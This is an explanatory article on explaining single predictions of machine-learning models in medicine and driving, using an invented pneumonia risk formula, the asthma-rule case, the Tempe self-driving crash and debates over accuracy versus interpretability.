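# Explaining individual predictions of machine-learning models in medicine, driving and other life-critical uses

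## What does it mean to explain one prediction rather than the whole model?

A predictive model, or predictor, is a function that takes a description of a case and returns an answer, which may be a class (pneumonia or no pneumonia), a score (a 12 per cent risk of death) or an action (brake). The items in the description are the model's features. In a hospital they might be a patient's age, blood pressure and earlier illnesses, and in a self-driving car, the pixels of a camera image. The most common way to build such a function is supervised machine learning. Engineers collect past cases whose outcomes they know, and a learning algorithm, rather than a person, adjusts the function's internal numbers, its parameters, until the outputs come close to those outcomes. The engineers hope the function will also do well on new cases, where nobody knows the outcome yet.

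Many of the resulting functions are hard to follow. A neural network can contain millions of parameters, and a person learns very little from reading them one by one. *A Survey of Methods for Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) uses the term black box for a model whose internals are either unknown to the observer or known but beyond human understanding. Publication would solve the problem if a company were keeping a simple formula secret, but a doctor would learn little from the published parameters of a large neural network.

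Explaining one prediction means showing why a black-box model gave a particular output for one input, such as a patient's data. Researchers call this a local explanation, an outcome explanation or an outcome interpretation. Global interpretability means understanding how the model behaves over all its possible inputs. Mitros and Mac Namee (2018), in *A Categorisation of Post-hoc Explanations for Predictive Models*, describe the difference as one between asking why the model behaved as it did in a particular case and asking what it has learned. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, illustrate it with a neural network that predicts whether patients in critical care will die. A global method gives age one importance score for the whole network, while a local method gives it a separate score for each patient.

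Medical programs did not always pose this difficulty. MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised on infectious diseases, used if-then rules taken from medical experts and could translate each rule into English. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, a chapter by Scott, Clancey and colleagues revised from a 1977 paper, reproduces some of its answers. A doctor who asked how the program knew that an organism was *E. coli* got a list of three rules that supported the conclusion, with the program's degree of certainty after each, and a reminder that the doctor had already suggested *E. coli* in answer to an earlier question. MYCIN could give this outcome explanation easily because the listed rules were the ones that had produced the diagnosis, whereas a neural network has no such rules to list. However, as *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* notes, MYCIN held no justification for the rules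 themselves.

### A model small enough to check by hand

An invented example makes the difference between the two levels easier to see. The model below gives the risk, in per cent, that a pneumonia patient will die. It has three features, each either 0 or 1. A is 1 if the patient is 65 or over, B is 1 if the patient has low blood pressure, and S is 1 if the patient has asthma. The formula is

f = 5 + 10A + 15B + 20AB − 4S

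The numbers are made up, and no doctor should use them. The product AB equals 1 only for an older patient with low blood pressure, who gets 20 extra points on top of the 10 for age and the 15 for pressure. Statisticians call such a term an interaction. With three yes-or-no features there are only eight kinds of patient:

| 65 or over (A) | Low blood pressure (B) | Asthma (S) | Risk of death (f), per cent |
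|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | 5 |
| no | no | yes | 1 |
| yes | no | no | 15 |
| yes | no | yes | 11 |
| no | yes | no | 20 |
| no | yes | yes | 16 |
| yes | yes | no | 50 |
| yes | yes | yes | 46 |

One way to find which feature matters most in this model is to compare patients who differ in a single feature. Low blood pressure adds 15 points for a younger patient and 35 for an older one, an average of 25 over the table. Older age adds 10 points at normal pressure and 30 at low pressure, an average of 20. Asthma subtracts 4 points for every patient. By this measure, blood pressure matters most, followed by age, and asthma matters much less than either.

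For a young asthmatic with normal blood pressure, the model outputs 1. The reference patient, who has none of the three features, gets 5. Asthma accounts for the whole difference, because the two patients match on age and blood pressure. Yet asthma is the feature that matters least in the model overall. A doctor who knew only the global ranking and told this patient that blood pressure explained the difference would be wrong.

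The answer depends on the comparison. If the patient asks instead why the output was 1 rather than 16, blood pressure is the whole answer, because 16 is the output for a young asthmatic with low blood pressure. Many explanations of single outputs include a comparison like this, whether or not anyone states it.

Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) explain in *Interpretable machine learning* that features in a nonlinear model can interact, so a feature's importance can vary from case to case and differ from its importance for the whole model. In the toy model, for example, age is worth 10 points for some patients and 30 for others. The two can also differ without any interaction. Asthma is worth exactly 4 points for everyone who has it, but it ranks first for one patient and last for the model because patients differ in which features they have.

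### Four problems, and a definition of one of them

Guidotti and colleagues complained that each research community defined "explanation" differently. They surveyed the literature and sorted it into four problems.

Model explanation starts with a black box and a set of cases, and the task is to find a readable model that imitates the black box everywhere. A hospital that could query the toy model without seeing its formula might run it on all eight kinds of patient and fit a decision tree (a branching series of yes-or-no tests) to the outputs. The tree would then stand in for the whole model. Outcome explanation gives the reason for the output on one particular case and need not describe the model's behavior on others. Model inspection examines a specific property of the black box, such as how sensitive its output is to one feature, and typically produces a plot. Transparent box design starts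 with training data and no black box, and the task is to learn a model that people can read.

Guidotti and colleagues treat transparent design separately and group the other three together as reverse engineering, since the investigator often sees only what goes into the black box and what comes out. Reverse engineering is more commonly called post hoc explanation, in which a separate procedure produces the explanation after training. A transparent model is interpretable by design, so its own computation can serve as the explanation. A post hoc procedure doesn't change the model, so it cannot make the predictions worse. Murdoch and colleagues point out that using only simple models can reduce predictive accuracy when the underlying relationships are complicated, though the model then provides a much better description of what it learned. Researchers disagree about how large this loss of accuracy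 is in practice, and whether it occurs at all for a given medical problem.

For outcome explanation the survey gives a formal definition. Let b be the black box and x the case. The task is to find an explanation e that belongs to some domain of things people can understand, such as short rules or lists of weighted symptoms. It proceeds in two steps:

c = ζ(b, x)

e = ε(c, x)

First, a process ζ (zeta) builds a local predictor c, a simple, readable model that imitates b for cases near x. Then a function ε (epsilon) extracts the explanation from c and x. If c is a small decision tree, for example, ε might return the path that x takes through it. The notation comes from a companion paper by the same group, *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018). Unlike the survey, that paper separates the problem, which is only to find e, from the use of a local predictor, which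 is one approach to solving it. A heat map, which colours the parts of an image that counted most, need not involve a local predictor.

The companion paper illustrates the definition with a loan application. A 22-year-old with no job and no car applies for 10,000, and the black box rejects the application. The method generates artificial applicants who resemble this one, runs the black box on each, and fits a decision tree to the results. The tree gives the rule that applicants aged 25 or under who have no job and request more than 5,000 are refused. It also shows changes that would have reversed the decision, such as having a clerk's job and a car. This explanation doesn't describe how the black box treats a 60-year-old homeowner, which the definition doesn't require.

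The same two steps can be applied to the toy model. For the young asthmatic with normal pressure, the output is 1. Changing one feature at a time gives 11 if the patient is old, 16 if the pressure is low, and 5 if the asthma is removed. The formula c = 5 + 10A + 15B − 4S has no interaction terms and reproduces all four numbers, so it can serve as a local predictor. The explanation extracted from it is that the output is 1 rather than 5 because asthma subtracts 4.

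Researchers expect a simple imitation to succeed near x, even when the black box is complicated, because the line between "grant" and "refuse" is probably fairly straight close to any one applicant, however much it may twist over the whole range. *Scope of Interpretability*, a chapter of Molnar's textbook on the subject, gives the example of flat prices. The price of a flat may not rise in proportion to its size, but for a flat of 100 square metres, adding or removing 10 square metres may well change the price in a straight line. This assumption can fail. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, one of the best-known local methods, notes that if a model is highly nonlinear even close to the case in question, there may be no straight-line explanation that is true to it.

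### Accuracy, fidelity and faithfulness

Researchers call a model that imitates a black box a surrogate, and they can judge it by its accuracy or its fidelity. Accuracy, for either model, is the share of cases in which the output matches what really happened. Fidelity is the share of cases in which the surrogate's output matches the black box's.

Suppose a hospital raises an alarm whenever the toy model's risk is 20 per cent or more. The alarm goes off for three of the eight kinds of patient, those with risks of 20, 46 and 50 per cent. Someone who cannot see the formula proposes a surrogate rule that the alarm goes off when blood pressure is low. That rule picks out four kinds of patient and agrees with the model on seven of the eight, so its fidelity is 87.5 per cent. Now suppose one patient of each kind comes in and the model is right about six of them, so its accuracy is 75 per cent. The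 surrogate's fidelity is still 87.5 per cent, because fidelity measures agreement with the model rather than with the patients' outcomes, and a surrogate can therefore have perfect fidelity to a bad model.

The rule and the model disagree only on the young asthmatic with low blood pressure, whose risk is 16. The rule predicts an alarm, but the model gives none. If the hospital used the rule to explain this patient's result, it would be explaining an alarm that did not happen. High average fidelity is therefore weak support for any one explanation. An outcome explanation needs high fidelity on cases similar to the patient's.

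Fidelity also doesn't measure whether the surrogate reaches its answers in the same way as the model. Suppose nurses put a red wristband on every patient with low blood pressure and on nobody else. The rule "alarm if red wristband" then agrees with the model as often as the blood pressure rule does, so it has the same fidelity. But it isn't faithful, meaning it doesn't reflect what the model relied on, because the model has no information about wristbands. Murdoch and colleagues have a related notion, descriptive accuracy, which is the degree to which an interpretation captures the relationships a model has learned. They distinguish it from predictive accuracy to make clear that errors can arise both between the world and the model and between the model and its explanation.

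Researchers use the words "faithfulness" and "fidelity" loosely. Ribeiro and colleagues call an explanation "locally faithful" when it corresponds to how the model behaves near the case, which is closer to fidelity. Haufe and colleagues complain that researchers often give neither word a strict mathematical definition.

### From the whole to the part, and back

If a person can understand a whole model by reading it, they can explain any single prediction with little extra work. With a decision tree, they follow the patient's path from the first test to the last and list the tests along it. With the toy formula, they put in the patient's three values and see which terms remain.

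A correct explanation may still be longer than necessary. A path of twelve tests through a decision tree does fix the output, but perhaps three of the twelve would have been enough. In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) studied how hard it is to find the smallest such set, meaning the fewest features whose values settle the output whatever the other features are. As one would expect, for linear models, which add up weighted features, this is easier for one input than for all inputs at once. For decision trees, which are widely regarded as readable, they proved the opposite. The smallest set that works for every input can be found in polynomial time, roughly a manageable number of steps, while finding the smallest set for one given input is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast on every tree.

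The reverse inference, from one prediction to the whole model, fails. The local predictor for the young asthmatic, c = 5 + 10A + 15B − 4S, is exact for six of the eight kinds of patient, including the young asthmatic and every patient who differs in one feature. But for an older patient with low blood pressure and no asthma, the predictor gives 30 and the model gives 50. If that patient also has asthma, the predictor gives 26 and the model gives 46. A doctor who used the local predictor to describe the whole model would underestimate its output by 20 points in the two groups at greatest risk. Ribeiro and colleagues state the general rule that global fidelity would imply local fidelity, but not the reverse.

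Researchers also combine many local explanations to summarise a whole model. In *Consensus of state of the art mortality prediction models*, Jones, Deligianni and colleagues (2023) used the health records of about 380,000 people aged 50 or over in and around Glasgow to find which features mattered most to six models that predicted death from any cause or sudden death. For some of the models, they ran LIME on every patient record and averaged the results into one ranking. Different models produced rather different rankings, partly because many clinical features carry nearly the same information and a model can rely on either of two such features. When the researchers grouped related features, a measure of overlap between the rankings for sudden death rose from 0.32 to 0.71.

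An average of this kind answers the global question of what matters across a population, but it can't replace a readable model or be turned back into an explanation for any one person. In the toy model, age adds 20 points on average, though it doesn't add exactly 20 for any patient.

### Why this output, whether it is right, and what makes people ill

Suppose the doctor now has a perfectly faithful explanation of the young asthmatic's score. The model put the risk at 1 per cent, against 5 per cent for the reference patient, because this patient has asthma. The explanation describes how the model reached the score, but it gives the doctor no reason to believe the score and establishes nothing about asthma itself.

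Whether the score is correct depends on what happens to young asthmatics with pneumonia. If 10 per cent of them die, the score is badly wrong, but that doesn't make the explanation of it any less accurate. Likewise, a heat map might accurately show that a car braked because of a shadow on the road, even though the car should not have braked.

The minus sign for asthma in the toy formula reflects a real finding. Murdoch and colleagues recount a study of 14,199 pneumonia patients in which a model fitted to 46 features associated asthma with a lower risk of death. Asthma does not protect people from pneumonia. The hospitals had treated the asthmatic patients aggressively because they were at greater risk, and the treatment had worked. The association in the records was real, but anyone who read it as cause and effect and gave asthmatics lower priority for admission would have raised those patients'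 risk of dying.

The explanation helped in that case because it showed researchers something they knew to be absurd. Ribeiro and colleagues base their argument for explanations on cases like this. In their example, a model predicts flu, and the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The doctor, who knows a lot about flu, can then judge whether to trust the prediction.

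Haufe and colleagues think this is much less safe than it looks, and their objection is mathematical. Suppose a model predicts Y from two features, X₁ and X₂, where X₂ is independent of Y and X₁ = Y − X₂. X₂ alone is useless for predicting Y, but the best possible model is X₁ + X₂, which recovers Y exactly and gives both features a weight of 1. X₂ is in the formula only to cancel its own effect on X₁. Statisticians call it a suppressor variable. In medicine, a disease might be related to blood pressure but not to age. If normal blood pressure changes with age, a good model uses age to correct the reading. An explanation that lists age among the reasons describes the formula correctly, but a doctor who knows that age is irrelevant to the disease may reject a sound model, and one who trusts the model may come to believe that age is a risk factor. The same thing happens with a model that is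 interpretable by design, because readers can misinterpret the weight of 1 even when they can see it.

A defender of such explanations could reply that X₂ does enter the calculation, so any account of the model that left it out would be false. That seems right about the model. Haufe and colleagues answer that the model's output in this example is statistically independent of X₂, so it is no longer clear what "using" a feature means. Their constructed, two-variable example proves that an expert can be misled in this way. It cannot show how often this happens on a ward, although the researchers say that suppressors are common in real data. A doctor's surprise at an explanation is at least a reason to investigate the model, but it is not enough to reject it.

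Part of the difficulty is that "important" has several meanings. According to *Null importance* (2026), people who call a feature relevant may mean that it is associated with the outcome, adds information that the other features lack, improves the predictions, changes the output of one particular fitted function, or has a causal effect. Age in the blood pressure example improves the predictions and changes the output, but it has no association with the disease when taken alone and does not cause it, so no single score could report its importance in every sense.

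*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) says that methods which score each feature's contribution to a prediction explain, by default, "the model, not the world". Published papers often confuse the two. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives examples from applied work, including the claims that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by that feature's score, and that a feature with a higher score matters more to the underlying phenomenon. Neither claim follows without strong further assumptions. A score can have a causal meaning under certain conditions, but these include a correct diagram of what causes what, which the explanation does not supply.

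When choosing a treatment, doctors need to distinguish what changes the model's output from what changes the patient's outcome. A drug that brought an older patient's low blood pressure back to normal would change B from 1 to 0 and lower the toy model's output by 35 points. It would take a clinical trial to find out whether the drug would also lower the patient's chance of dying.

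## Why would a doctor or a passenger need the reason and not only the answer?

Engineers call a system life-critical if its failure could kill someone. Fridman, Ding and colleagues (2017), in *Arguing Machines*, narrow this to systems in which a single wrong decision is likely to harm a person directly, with no long chain of events in between. They study automated driving and list medicine, aviation, nuclear engineering and autonomous weapons as other examples.

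Accuracy is an average over many cases, but a doctor has to decide about one patient. If a model is right about 95 patients in 100, that figure doesn't help the doctor tell whether this patient is one of the other five, but a reason for the model's answer might. People want reasons for several purposes, though, and an explanation of a single prediction serves some of them much better than others.

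### The asthma rule

The misleading link between asthma and a lower risk of death first came to light in the mid-1990s, when a large research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was to admit patients at high risk and treat the others as outpatients, which is cheaper and, for someone at low risk, safer than a stay in hospital. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, recount what happened. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one set of records they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted features. (The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is guessing.)

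The project also trained a program that learned if-then rules. It was less accurate, but people could read its rules. One rule was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. Caruana, who worked on the project, writes in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that the researchers showed this rule to the doctors. The doctors replied that the pattern in the data was probably real, because hospitals usually admitted asthmatics with pneumonia at once, often straight to intensive care.

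The researchers concluded that the neural networks must have learned the same thing from the same records, so hospitals that used them to decide whom to admit would have sent asthmatics home.

Ordinary testing would not have caught this. Researchers normally test a model on patients left out of the training data, but those patients came from the same records, in which asthmatics received intensive care and tended to survive. The low scores for asthmatics correctly reflected how often they die with the care they usually get, whereas the admission decision depends on how often they would die without it.

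The researchers could have fixed the asthma problem in the networks, for example by removing asthma from the features, but they rejected the networks because nobody could tell what else needed fixing. They reasoned that pregnant women with pneumonia might also have received aggressive treatment, in which case a network would recommend sending them home too. They chose logistic regression instead. It had made the same mistake about asthma, but the mistake was visible as a negative weight, which a person could change to zero or to a positive number.

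These worries were reasonable. Caruana and colleagues returned to one set of the records with an additive model, which people can read term by term, and found the asthma effect again. They also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk of death, which the 1990s project had not noticed. They suspect that early and aggressive care is again the cause, but recommend further investigation before anyone edits the model.

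The researchers found the asthma rule by reading a statement about all patients. An explanation of one asthmatic's score could also have exposed it, if a doctor had asked for the explanation and been surprised by it. But explanations for patients without asthma would probably have looked normal, and a mistake about pregnant women would have stayed hidden until a pregnant patient arrived.

Whether the rule is a mistake depends on the use. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, says the unrepaired model is a good one for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. An insurer wants to forecast how asthmatics will fare under existing care, and the minus sign is right for that purpose.

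### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car controlled by software killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had built the driving system into a Volvo SUV, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), uses the car's recorded data to reconstruct how the system labelled the woman and where it expected her to go. The system first detected her by radar, and all later labels came from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

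| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none |
| 5.2 | other (unknown object) | standing still |
| 4.2 | vehicle | standing still |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between standing still and the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | standing still |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
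| 1.5 | other | standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, on a collision course |

The woman was walking steadily across the road the whole time. The system missed this because it was designed to discard an object's earlier positions whenever the object's label changed, and to predict its path as if it had just appeared. It predicted that an unknown object would stay where it was and that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would follow the lane. Her label changed so often that the system never accumulated enough positions to show that she was crossing.

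At 1.5 seconds before impact, the car planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and only braking harder than the software's limit of 7 metres per second squared could have prevented the collision. The engineers had programmed a one-second pause in braking for such emergencies, because they worried that false alarms might cause violent manoeuvres. When the pause ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the car sounded an alert and began a plan to slow gradually. The car, still travelling at about 39 miles per hour, did not brake as hard as it could because its design allowed that only if braking would avoid the collision altogether.

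These records explain well why the car didn't brake, but are much less informative about the labels. The timeline shows that the lidar system labelled the woman a vehicle at 4.2 seconds and a bicycle at 2.6, but not what in the laser measurements led to either label. The NTSB's account of this point is not quite consistent. In one passage it says the system failed to recognise a pedestrian because there was no crosswalk, which the design didn't allow for. In another it says the system could identify pedestrians but would not predict that they would cross there, and it attributes the wrong labels to the general difficulty of identifying objects. To settle the matter, someone would have to use the stored sensor data to explain the individual classifications.

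Uber made the system safer without that explanation. It changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes, to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and to brake in an emergency without the pause. It also left on the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, which it had previously disabled during tests. In Uber's simulation of the crash, a later version of the software recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and stopped the car in time.

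### Hospital marks in medical images

A suspicious feature is harder to find in an X-ray than it was in the earlier pneumonia study, because the model receives a grid of pixels rather than a list of named features. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, trained neural networks on images from two American hospital systems. About 34 per cent of the images from one system showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 per cent from the other. A network could identify an image's hospital system almost perfectly, partly from the metal markers that technicians place at the edge of the picture to show left and right. Ranking the pooled images by hospital system alone gave an AUC of 0.86 for pneumonia. The network trained on both systems had an AUC of 0.93 on new images from them and 0.82 on images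 from a third.

Hip X-rays gave a more extreme result. In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019), Badgeley, Zech and colleagues found that a network could identify the scanner model without error and could often detect whether a doctor had marked the scan as urgent. Its AUC for fractures was 0.78. When the researchers tested it on a set in which patients with and without fractures were matched on personal details and on how the hospital had handled them, the AUC fell to 0.52, about the same as chance.

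Heat maps of individual images helped to reveal the metal markers. But the drop from 0.78 to 0.52 is stronger evidence, because it measures how much the network's success depended on features like these, something no explanation of a single X-ray could show.

### What people use a reason for

A doctor at the bedside mainly wants to know whether this particular answer is wrong, so they need an explanation of that one prediction. If it lists asthma as the reason for a low risk, the doctor can disregard the score for this patient without knowing anything else about the model. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, a study of HIV care, one clinician said they would click to see the reasons if the model rated a patient as high risk and they thought the risk was moderate or low, but probably not if they agreed with the model. This saves time, but it misses cases in which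 the clinician and the model make the same mistake. The check also depends on the doctor knowing something relevant. A heat map that highlights part of a lung won't alarm anyone, even if the network is responding to the type of scanner.

Some errors in single cases can be caught without an explanation. Fridman and colleagues run a second, separately trained model on the same task and call in a person when the two disagree. They tested this on a standard collection of photographs, counting an answer as wrong if the correct label was not among the model's five best guesses. The first model was wrong on 8.0 per cent of the images, and the two models disagreed on 23.3 per cent. Sending the disputed images to a person would cut the error rate to 2.8 per cent if the person were always right, compared with 6.2 per cent if the same number of images were chosen at random. In driving, the method picked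 out 90.4 per cent of the moments when Tesla Autopilot had disengaged in situations that human reviewers considered difficult. A disagreement shows only that something may be wrong, so the person still has to work out what. But a driver with a second or two to react has no time to read an explanation.

Sometimes the doctor accepts the answer and needs the reason to choose what to do next. Caruana and colleagues describe two patients to whom a model gave the same chance, about 93 per cent, of returning to hospital within 30 days, against an average of about 9 per cent. The first had been admitted 19 times in the past year, and large doses of an antibiotic and of a heart drug also contributed to the score. The second patient's score came mainly from six drugs that pointed to aggressive chemotherapy for a cancer that might not be responding. To keep these patients well, a hospital would have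 to do quite different things for each. A ranking of features for the whole model would be identical for both, so only an explanation of each prediction distinguishes them. Caruana and colleagues leave it to medical experts to infer why a patient received the drugs and what that means.

Patients need a different kind of explanation. According to *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, doctors should tell patients in everyday words what a result means, how far they can rely on it and whether it changes their options, and should keep the computer's estimate separate from their own recommendation. A list of weighted features provides little of this. Doctors also need to know how well the model performed when tested on similar patients, and they need medical knowledge to explain the options.

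A patient who wants to contest a decision needs to know what it was based on. For example, the toy pneumonia model raises an alarm when the risk reaches 20 per cent. A young patient with low blood pressure and no asthma scores 20, which triggers the alarm. If a clerk wrongly records asthma, the score is 16 and there is no alarm. The patient can correct the record only after learning that asthma made the difference, and a general description of the model would not show that it did so in this case. Whether patients have a right to this information is a legal question.

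Assigning responsibility requires a reliable record of the event, but much of the evidence lies outside the model. In the Tempe crash, even a perfect explanation of why the lidar system labelled the pedestrian a bicycle would have changed little of that evidence. The employee in the driver's seat was streaming a video on a phone and looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond and could have avoided the crash. It criticised Uber for cutting the crew from two people to one about five months earlier, for rarely checking footage from the cameras inside its cars, and for the braking design. It also found that the pedestrian had crossed unsafely.

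To repair a model, engineers need to know how it works in general. The researchers had to know how asthma affected every patient's score before they could change its weight, and Uber changed a rule that applied to every object on the road. An odd explanation for a single case can lead engineers to look for a fault, as the metal markers did, but correcting only that case would leave the fault in place for the next patient. After the repair, they need new tests to check whether it worked.

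### Should accuracy count for more?

London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, argues that requiring computers to give reasons holds them to a higher standard than medical treatments. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it worked, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although its mechanism remains uncertain. Evidence that the drugs helped patients justified their use. London also assumes that readable models tend to be less accurate. If so, choosing one harms some patients' health, and unless there is proof of a compensating benefit, a general preference for simpler models is "a lethal prejudice".

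Others extend the comparison to doctors, who often cannot give the true reasons for their judgments and invent plausible ones afterwards, yet their colleagues accept their advice. There is some evidence that the public would agree with London. In *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) asked two citizens' juries to choose between accuracy and explanation. The jurors were less likely to prefer explanation in healthcare than in other fields.

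The comparison with drugs is a good argument against banning black boxes from medicine altogether, but it depends on the kind of evidence available. A clinical trial measures what happens when doctors use a drug, by comparing patients who receive it with patients who don't. The pneumonia networks had been tested only on old records, where they performed excellently. London's argument would support them after a successful trial in which hospitals used them to decide on admissions. The researchers kept them out of such a trial because they could not tell which patients it would endanger. Until there is evidence from actual use, being able to inspect the model is one of the few protections available.

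Other critics doubt that explanations provide even this much protection. In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam object to using post hoc explanations to reassure a doctor about a single case. A heat map may show which area of a chest X-ray a model concentrated on, but not whether it responded to a sign of disease there or to something irrelevant, and doctors tend to assume it was a sign of disease. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend testing models thoroughly on varied groups of patients instead. In *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), Babic, Gerke and colleagues point out that many explanations come from a surrogate model, so a doctor who reads them may wrongly think they understand the black box.

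In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) defend interpretability but concede much of this. In their example, a tool highlights the features of a breast scan that led a model to classify the patient as high-risk. Even if the features look relevant, the highlighting gives a doctor who disagrees with the result little reason to change their mind. They complain that researchers have concentrated on explaining answers and neglected to justify them by showing that they are good. Their three-part case for interpretability therefore rests mainly on models that people can understand directly.

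One argument for giving reasons starts from what doctors want. Some pathologists in an earlier study expected a program only to point out suspicious areas, which they would then examine themselves, and did not think it had to be very accurate. If doctors refuse to use a black box, its accuracy benefits nobody, so designers have a reason to build something readable even if the doctors' preference is only prejudice. This doesn't show that the doctors are right, and designers could respond equally well by trying to change their minds.

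Hatherley and colleagues' more important argument is that a model's accuracy helps patients only through what doctors do with the model. Experts often reject a program's advice after seeing it make a mistake, even when following it would lead to better results, and they do this more when they find the program opaque. A slightly less accurate model could therefore do more good if doctors used it well. This is a prediction about behavior, though, and it could go the other way if a readable model made doctors too trusting. Hatherley and colleagues claim only that the outcome will often be uncertain in advance and that less accurate models may do better under some conditions. London asked for proof of a compensating benefit, and this argument gives a reason to look for one but doesn't prove that it exists. Experiments on how explanations affect decisions are directly relevant to that question.

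Finally, they cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who denies that readable models have to be less accurate, at least for data with meaningful features such as age and blood pressure. Results on the pneumonia records support her. The additive model of Caruana and colleagues reached an AUC of 0.857, against 0.846 for random forests, a method that combines many decision trees and is hard to read. The neural networks of the 1990s reached roughly 0.86 on these records, about 0.02 more than logistic regression. Choosing logistic regression therefore gave up some accuracy, but twenty years later a hospital could have had a readable model with almost no loss of accuracy. X-rays are a harder case because a single pixel means nothing to a doctor.

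### What clinicians ask for

Interviews with doctors and nurses give some support to both sides. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units about a program that warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient may deteriorate. For each of two patients, they showed the interviewees the three main factors behind the warning, as identified by two explanation methods that disagreed. For one patient, only one method named the vital sign that had triggered the alarm.

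The disagreement did not bother the clinicians much, as long as the warning was correct. Six of the 14 said that accurate predictions earn more trust than accurate explanations. One senior nurse would take a warning seriously even if the explanation was poor, because it was the staff's job to find out what was wrong with the patient. This is close to London's position, but it suits a warning, which only prompts someone to examine the patient. A wrong reason does more harm when the model advises sending the patient home. Because both warnings were correct, the study could not show how the clinicians would have reacted to a bad explanation of a false alarm.

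The clinicians did want explanations for complicated or unfamiliar cases, and thought that junior staff would need them most. They saw little use for explanations when allocating beds or ordering routine blood tests. Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most when a tool is new and less once its users have seen it perform well. Twelve of the 14 clinicians said they would trust the program more if it agreed with their own reasoning. But an explanation can match a doctor's reasoning without accurately describing how the model reached its answer. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* describes the danger as the "white box paradox", in which a persuasive explanation leads people to trust wrong advice.

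Asked what a good explanation would contain, ten of the 14 wanted information they could act on in time, such as the trend in a patient's breathing rate. They already knew the length of the hospital stay, though it may well improve a model's predictions. Six asked how certain the prediction was. In *Clinicians' Voice* (2024), another interview study, clinicians stressed that they wanted background on the model as well as its predictions and explanations. Showing how much each feature contributed to a prediction provides neither the prediction's certainty nor background on the model.

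Mingels (2026) found a similar preference for practical guidance in a new analysis of interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The clinicians cared less about technical transparency than about how to use a result and act on it in their work. The AI experts concentrated on technical characteristics and performance measures. The clinicians largely left questions of trust and accountability to their institutions, but reported little legal or organisational support for handling a system's errors.

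## How is a prediction divided among its inputs?

When a hospital program lists the main factors behind a warning, the list usually comes from a feature attribution, an explanation that gives each feature a number for its share in one prediction. The number is positive if the feature raised the output and negative if it lowered it. If the features are pixels, software can draw the numbers over the picture as a heat map.

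Attribution is harder when one feature's effect depends on another, as in the toy pneumonia model, f = 5 + 10A + 15B + 20AB − 4S. An older patient with low blood pressure and asthma (A = B = S = 1) has a risk of 46 per cent, compared with 5 per cent for the reference patient, who has none of the three features. Of the 41-point difference, asthma accounts for −4, age for at least 10 and low blood pressure for at least 15. The remaining 20 points come from the interaction between age and low blood pressure, and the formula does not determine how to divide them between the two. Attribution methods give this patient different explanations mainly because they treat those 20 points differently.

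### Removing one feature at a time

The most direct method is to take out one feature, run the model again and record how far the output falls:

rᵢ = f(x) − f(x without feature i)

According to *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (Carrillo, Cantú and Noriega, 2021), Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko proposed explaining single predictions in this way in 2008. The method works on any black-box model because it only requires running the model on altered cases. It also takes little computation, since a model with 22 features needs only 23 runs.

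Most models can't run with a value missing, so "without" a feature means with some other value in its place. For the toy model, the obvious substitute is the reference patient's value, 0. Without older age, the risk is 16, so age scores 46 − 16 = 30. Without low blood pressure, the risk is 11, so blood pressure scores 35. Without asthma, the risk is 50, so asthma scores −4. These scores sum to 61, although there are only 41 points to divide, because removing either age or blood pressure also removes their 20-point interaction, which is therefore counted twice. Starting from the reference patient and adding each feature on its own instead gives scores of 10, 15 and −4. These sum to only 21, because the interaction applies only when older age and low blood pressure are both present.

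The scores can also be too low when one feature can stand in for another. Suppose an alarm goes off if either of two blood tests is abnormal, and a patient's tests are both abnormal. Removing either result alone leaves the alarm on, so each test scores zero and the explanation contains no reason for the alarm.

The arithmetic is correct. The model's output would fall by 35 points if the blood pressure reading alone were normal. A nurse who suspects that the reading is faulty needs that number, even though it isn't blood pressure's share of the total.

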